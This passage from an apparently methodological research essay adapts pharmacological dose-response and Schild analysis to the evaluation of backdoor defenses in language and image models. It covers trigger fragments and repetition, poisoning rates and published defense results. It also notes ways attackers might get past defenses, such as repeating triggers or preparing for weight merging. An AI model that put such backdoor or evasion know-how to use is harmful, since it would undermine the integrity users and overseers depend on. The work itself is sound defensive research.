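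The missing experiment would require fairly few answers. A five-token trigger could be tested at six doses, from zero to five tokens, and at a seventh dose of two full copies. With 100 prompts per dose, that would take 700 answers per checkpoint. Dubiński and colleagues collected 1,600 answers from each model just to compare the coding prompt with no prompt.

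## Comparing defenses by their effect on the curve

Besides fine-tuning, ways to weaken a backdoor include deleting suspicious parts of the network, merging its weights with those of a clean model, and changing the prompt before it reaches the model. Papers usually compare these defenses by the success rate that remains with the full trigger. When pharmacologists compare antagonists, which are drugs that block the effect of another drug, they use whole dose-response curves, because two antagonists that block one dose equally well can differ greatly at a higher dose.

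### Antagonists that a larger dose overcomes

An agonist is a drug that activates a receptor and produces a response. According to *In vitro pharmacology*, a university guide, a competitive antagonist binds reversibly to the same region of the receptor as the agonist without activating the receptor. The two drugs compete, so a higher dose of the agonist can overcome the block. On a logarithmic dose axis, the antagonist shifts the agonist's curve to the right without changing its height.

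*New insights in insurmountable antagonism* (Vauquelin, Van Liefde and colleagues, 2002) calls an antagonist surmountable if it only moves the curve to the right. An insurmountable antagonist also lowers the maximum, so no dose of the agonist can restore the original response.

The dose ratio measures the size of a shift. *Predicting compounds that interact with the 2 known agonist-induced conformations* defines it as the agonist concentration needed to produce a given response with the antagonist present, divided by the concentration needed to produce the same response without it. If the two curves are parallel, the ratio is the same at every response level, so researchers can divide the EC50 with the antagonist by the EC50 without it.

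For a competitive antagonist, the dose ratio follows from how the drugs share the receptors. Let A and B be the concentrations of agonist and antagonist, and let K_A and K_B be the concentrations at which each drug alone occupies half the receptors. The agonist then occupies this share of them:

A / (A + K_A · (1 + B/K_B))

The antagonist has the same effect as multiplying K_A by 1 + B/K_B. The agonist concentration must rise by that factor to occupy the same share of receptors, so the dose ratio (DR) is:

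DR = 1 + B/K_B

Subtracting 1 and taking logarithms gives:

log(DR − 1) = log B − log K_B

Schild analysis measures the dose ratio (DR) at several antagonist concentrations (B) and plots log(DR − 1) against log B. A competitive antagonist gives a straight line with a slope of 1. The line crosses zero at K_B, the antagonist concentration that doubles the agonist dose needed for the same response. If K_B is 10 nanomolar, the dose ratio is 2 at 10 nanomolar, 11 at 100 and 101 at 1,000. In *Murine startle mutant Nmf11 affects the structural stability of the glycine receptor*, researchers measured the response to glycine alone and with three concentrations of the antagonist strychnine. The slopes did not differ significantly from 1, so they fixed the slope at 1 and calculated K_B from the line.

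The method makes strong assumptions: the antagonist must compete with the agonist at a single type of receptor, and both drugs must reach equilibrium with the receptor during the response. *Effects of first and second generation antihistamines on muscarinic induced mucus gland* describes a case where the response to histamine faded too quickly for equilibrium. The data for one antihistamine were used to estimate the concentration that doubles the histamine dose needed for a given response. Fitting the slope freely gave a slope of 1.6 and an estimate about 20,000 times lower than fixing the slope at 1, with a very wide margin of error.

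Even a straight Schild plot does not prove competition. *Antagonism of propofol anesthesia by alkyl-fluorobenzene derivatives* reports roughly straight plots for two compounds that counteract an anesthetic. The researchers still rejected the competitive explanation because the dose-response curves did not shift in parallel, the slopes of the Schild plots were above 1, and anesthetics act on many targets.

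Researchers look first at the maximum response (Emax). *Agonist bias and agonist‐dependent antagonism at corticotrophin releasing factor receptors* tested whether the antagonist had changed Emax, then used Schild analysis if it had not and a method for insurmountable antagonists if it had.

### Two defenses that leave the same success rate

The same check would distinguish defenses that look identical in a standard test. In this invented example, a backdoor with a five-token trigger has a baseline of 0, an Emax of 0.99, an EC50 of two tokens and a slope of 3. Defense X only raises the EC50, to 10 tokens, and defense Y only lowers Emax, to 0.117.

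| Trigger tokens | No defense | Defense X | Defense Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 (full trigger) | 93.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 (two copies) | 98.2% | 49.5% | 11.6% |
| 20 (four copies) | 98.9% | 88.0% | 11.7% |

Defenses X and Y both cut the success rate of the full trigger from 93% to 11%, so a paper that tested only the full trigger would report the same result for both. But with four copies of the trigger, the backdoor fires on 88% of prompts under X and 12% under Y. Y is therefore the better defense against an attacker who can repeat the trigger, while X is better against accidental activation by fragments.

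The dose ratio fully describes the effect of X because it is 5 at every response level. An attacker would therefore need 25 tokens, or five copies, to get back to a response of 93%. For Y, the ratio depends on the response level. It is 1 if calculated from the EC50s, 2.4 at a response of 5%, and 5 at a response of 11%. Above 11.7%, the ratio is undefined because no dose produces such a response. Since no single ratio describes a defense like Y, the number to report is the new maximum response.

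Testing only the full trigger can also make a useful defense look worthless. For a backdoor that runs from 0 to 100%, the Hill equation gives the odds of firing at dose d:

f / (1 − f) = (d/EC50)^n

A defense with a dose ratio of r divides the odds that the attack succeeds by r^n. Dividing the odds by 10 lowers a success rate of 50% to 9%, but a rate of 99.9% only to 99%. A defense tested on a very potent backdoor may therefore seem to fail even though it has shifted the curve a long way. Testing it with fragments of the trigger would reveal the shift.

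### Does repeating the trigger raise the dose?

The last two rows of the table assume that two copies of a five-token trigger act like ten tokens. Existing experiments only partly support this. The older text classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested often needed several copies of a trigger before the label flipped, so repetition increased the effect. Shen and colleagues also varied how many copies each poisoned training example contained. Models trained with many copies needed more copies to respond than models trained with few. The best of five models had seen three copies per example and needed 1.16 copies on average to flip a label.

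Those measurements come from undefended models, so they do not show whether repetition can overcome a defense. A chat model trained on single triggers might treat a doubled trigger as a similar but incorrect string. A filter that looks for odd strings in the prompt would probably find four copies more easily than one, so a higher trigger dose would also strengthen the defense. Each defense therefore needs its own test of whether repetition can surmount it. An experimenter who writes the trigger once, twice and four times can report the rates by number of copies without deciding how many tokens the copies are equivalent to.

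### How researchers evaluate defenses now

*SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, most of them about image models. The most common poisoning rates in these papers are 1% and 5% of the training data. Only 5% of the papers use a rate as low as 0.5%, and 10% use a rate of 20%. The review does not count how many papers test a defense at more than one rate.

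The researchers then tested 15 defenses themselves on image classifiers, at four poisoning rates and without any poison. This table shows how often attacks still succeeded against six of the defenses on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The figures are averages over several attacks and four types of network.

| Defense | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy with no attack |
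|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 55.3% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |

Of the six defenses, Metasift leaves the lowest attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and the second highest at 20%. Trap and Replace goes from third lowest to lowest. Either defense could therefore look best in a paper that tested only one poisoning rate.

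Part of this change may arise because the averages for 5% and 20% leave out one of the attacks, Narcissus. It adds its trigger only to pictures in the target class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't poison more than that. But Metasift nearly swaps places with Trap and Replace between 0.5% and 1%, where Narcissus can be included.

The poisoning rate is also a training dose, so each column describes a different set of backdoors, all tested with complete triggers. The paper gives undefended success rates by attack and network but not by poisoning rate. It is unclear how much of the rise in success rate under Spectral Signatures, from 41% to 95%, comes from stronger backdoors and how much from a weaker defense. Abad and colleagues note that many other papers do not report undefended success rates, and readers cannot calculate a dose ratio without an undefended curve.

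Chance also affects the results. When the researchers repeated one setting ten times, with the same attack, network and poisoning rate, the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses.

For language models, the kind of attack can change the ranking of defenses more than the dose does. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared four published defenses on dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. Dirty-label attacks add the trigger to examples of other classes and change their labels to the target, while clean-label attacks add it only to examples that already have the target label.

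On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defenses BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success rates of dirty-label backdoors to 17% and 16%, but left those of clean-label backdoors at about 90%. RepGuard worked better against clean-label backdoors, leaving an average success rate of 31%, compared with 92% for dirty-label ones. DeCE left success rates of about 60% for both types. The pattern was the same on the other two models in the study, which were from the Gemma and Qwen families.

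Zeng and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. In dirty-label backdoors, the most common type of important feature became strongly active only when the poisoned model read a trigger. In clean-label backdoors, the most common type also took part in the model's ordinary work. This held in all 54 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and attack type. A defense that looks for isolated backdoor features would then miss most of a clean-label backdoor.

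The undefended rates in this study may be wrong. The comparison lists identical rates for all three models, which is unlikely, and the paper gives different rates for Llama elsewhere. For one dirty-label phrase trigger, the two Llama figures are 98.2% and 64.5%. The reversal between the defenses is too large for this discrepancy to explain, but a precise before-and-after comparison would need the correct undefended rates.

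A trigger curve for a dirty-label backdoor would not have predicted how well BEEAR works against a clean-label one, so testing more doses can't replace testing a variety of attacks. Curves could still show how a defense fails. RepGuard's 92% might mean that it has no effect on dirty-label backdoors, or that it shifts their curves too little to show up when the trigger is complete.

### The points that *Lethe* supplies

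*Lethe* reports its results much as most defense papers do, so it is a useful example of what a reader can reconstruct. Its defense merges the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model trained on about 10% of the training data. It also dilutes the trigger in the prompt by adding dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words.

One of the test backdoors has two trigger words, "instantly" and "frankly", and makes the model label the emotion in any text as joy. With Llama-2, the tables supply these points of its curve:

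| Trigger in the text | Before the defense | After the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | Not given | Not given |
| One word | Not given | Not given |
| Both words | 100% | 3.1% |
| Both words, twice | Not given | Not given |

The paper also reports that accuracy on clean texts rose from 91.3% to 93.0%. This does not replace the baseline, because it doesn't show how many of the 7% of errors after the defense were texts wrongly labeled as joy. If enough of them were, the remaining 3.1% could all be ordinary mistakes, and the backdoor would be gone. The backdoor could also have survived with a low maximum or a high EC50. Testing the same texts without the trigger would show whether the 3.1% are ordinary mistakes, and testing them with two copies of the trigger would help distinguish a low maximum from a high EC50.

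Results for the two parts of the defense suggest why the missing points matter. The definitions alone lowered the success rate only from 100% to 98.2%, and merging alone lowered it to 12.9%. Adding the definitions to the merged model cut the rate by about three quarters, from 12.9% to 3.1%. A rightward shift of the curve could produce this pattern, because it lowers the success rate much less near the top of the curve than further down. Other explanations are possible, and a test with a single trigger word could help distinguish them.

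### The dose of a defense and its side effects

A defense also has a dose, such as the number of clean examples, the share of the network the defender deletes, or the weight of the clean model in a merger. In the simplest kind of merger that *Lethe* considers, the new weights are t times the clean model's weights plus (1 − t) times the backdoored model's. Raising t from 0 to 1 moves the result from the unchanged backdoored model to the clean model.

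More of a defense can also do more damage to normal performance. In the CIFAR-100 results above, the networks classified about 80% of the pictures correctly without any defense or attack. Metasift reduced this to 12.6% even when there was no backdoor to remove. A network that gets most pictures wrong is of little use, so the attack's low success rate against Metasift at 0.5% poisoning is not a good reason to choose that defense. On ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of pictures, Metasift kept about 71% accuracy and left attack success rates below 2%. The researchers used each defense's default settings throughout, and settings that work on one dataset can be too strong for another.

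Many defense papers do not report how much clean accuracy is lost. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defense papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Most do not discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor. *Lethe* tests this at only one setting and finds that accuracy changes by less than one percentage point.

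*Lethe* also varies the dose of its defense, from 5% to 80% of the clean data, and finds that more data lowers the attack's success rate. It uses 10% to save computing time. That amount was less effective against an attacker who prepared for the merger by subtracting a clean model's weights beforehand. In that case, the success rate with the two-word trigger was 15.3% after the defense, instead of 3.1%.

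To compare defenses overall, the paper combines benefit and cost in one score, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy (CDA) and one minus the success rate:

DS = 100 · 2 · (1 − ASR) · CDA / (1 − ASR + CDA)

A defense that leaves a 10% backdoor success rate and 90% accuracy gets the same score, 90, as one that removes the backdoor completely but lowers accuracy to 82%. A bank and a video game company might choose differently between the two, but the score alone doesn't show how they differ.

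Plotting success rate and clean accuracy against the same defense dose would separate a defense's effect on the backdoor from its damage to the model. Pharmacologists make a similar comparison by dividing the dose that harms half of the subjects by the dose that helps half of them. This ratio can mislead if the curves are shallow. Suppose a defense removes half of the backdoor's response at dose s, with a Hill slope of 1. Removing 99% then takes a dose of 99s. If the loss of accuracy reaches half its maximum at 100s, the ratio is 100, which looks safe, but a defender who wants to remove 99% of the response has to accept nearly half of the maximum damage. It is safer to find the dose that lowers the success rate to the target and read the clean accuracy at that dose.

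A published result often comes from the most favorable point of such a curve. Zeng and colleagues built a defense that resets suspicious features to the values they have in a clean model. For each backdoor, they report the lowest backdoor success rate they achieved with minimal loss of accuracy. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, that rate was at most 15.4%. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, and so can't use it to choose the best setting. A curve over the number of reset features would show how much worse the defense performs at other settings.

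A full comparison needs the trigger curve at several defense doses. Testing seven trigger doses at four defense doses, with 100 prompts for each combination, takes 2,800 answers per backdoor, plus a clean accuracy test at each defense dose. Researchers who need to collect fewer answers could test only one fragment, the full trigger and two copies at each defense dose. This takes 1,200 answers and still distinguishes a defense like X from one like Y.

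### A network has no receptors

One objection to the pharmacological comparison is that the words "surmountable" and "insurmountable" might suggest an understanding of defenses that nobody has. Competitive antagonists shift a curve because two kinds of molecule compete for the same sites. A language model has no such sites, and nobody has identified anything that clean training data and a trigger compete for.

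But pharmacologists also use these words for the shape of a curve, whatever its cause. Vauquelin and colleagues list several explanations for a lowered maximum. The antagonist may stay on the receptor for a long time, bind at a different site, or act on a receptor that changes shape slowly, or the cell may pull its receptors inside. In each case, the curve looks similar and more agonist will not restore the full response.

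A dose-response curve can also shift or have a lower ceiling in an AI system that has nothing like a receptor. Software that deletes part of the trigger from every prompt shifts the curve, because writing more of the trigger makes up for the deletion. The ceiling drops if the software instead deletes the whole trigger from some prompts, since writing more of it has no effect on those prompts.

The features that Zeng and colleagues found to be active only in triggered, poisoned models may be the closest thing to one. Resetting them to fixed values should lower the curve's ceiling if the backdoor depends on them entirely, because a larger trigger dose could not reactivate them. If the backdoor can also use other features, a larger dose might get around the defense. The experiments used only complete triggers, so they can't distinguish these cases.

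The Schild constant, K_B, does not apply to neural networks. It describes how tightly an antagonist binds to a receptor, and its calculation assumes competition and equilibrium. A researcher could plot dose ratios measured at several amounts of clean training data, as in a Schild analysis, but a straight line with a slope of 1 would not show competition. The intercept would give only the amount of clean data that doubles the EC50 for one model, one trigger and one training recipe, not a binding constant.
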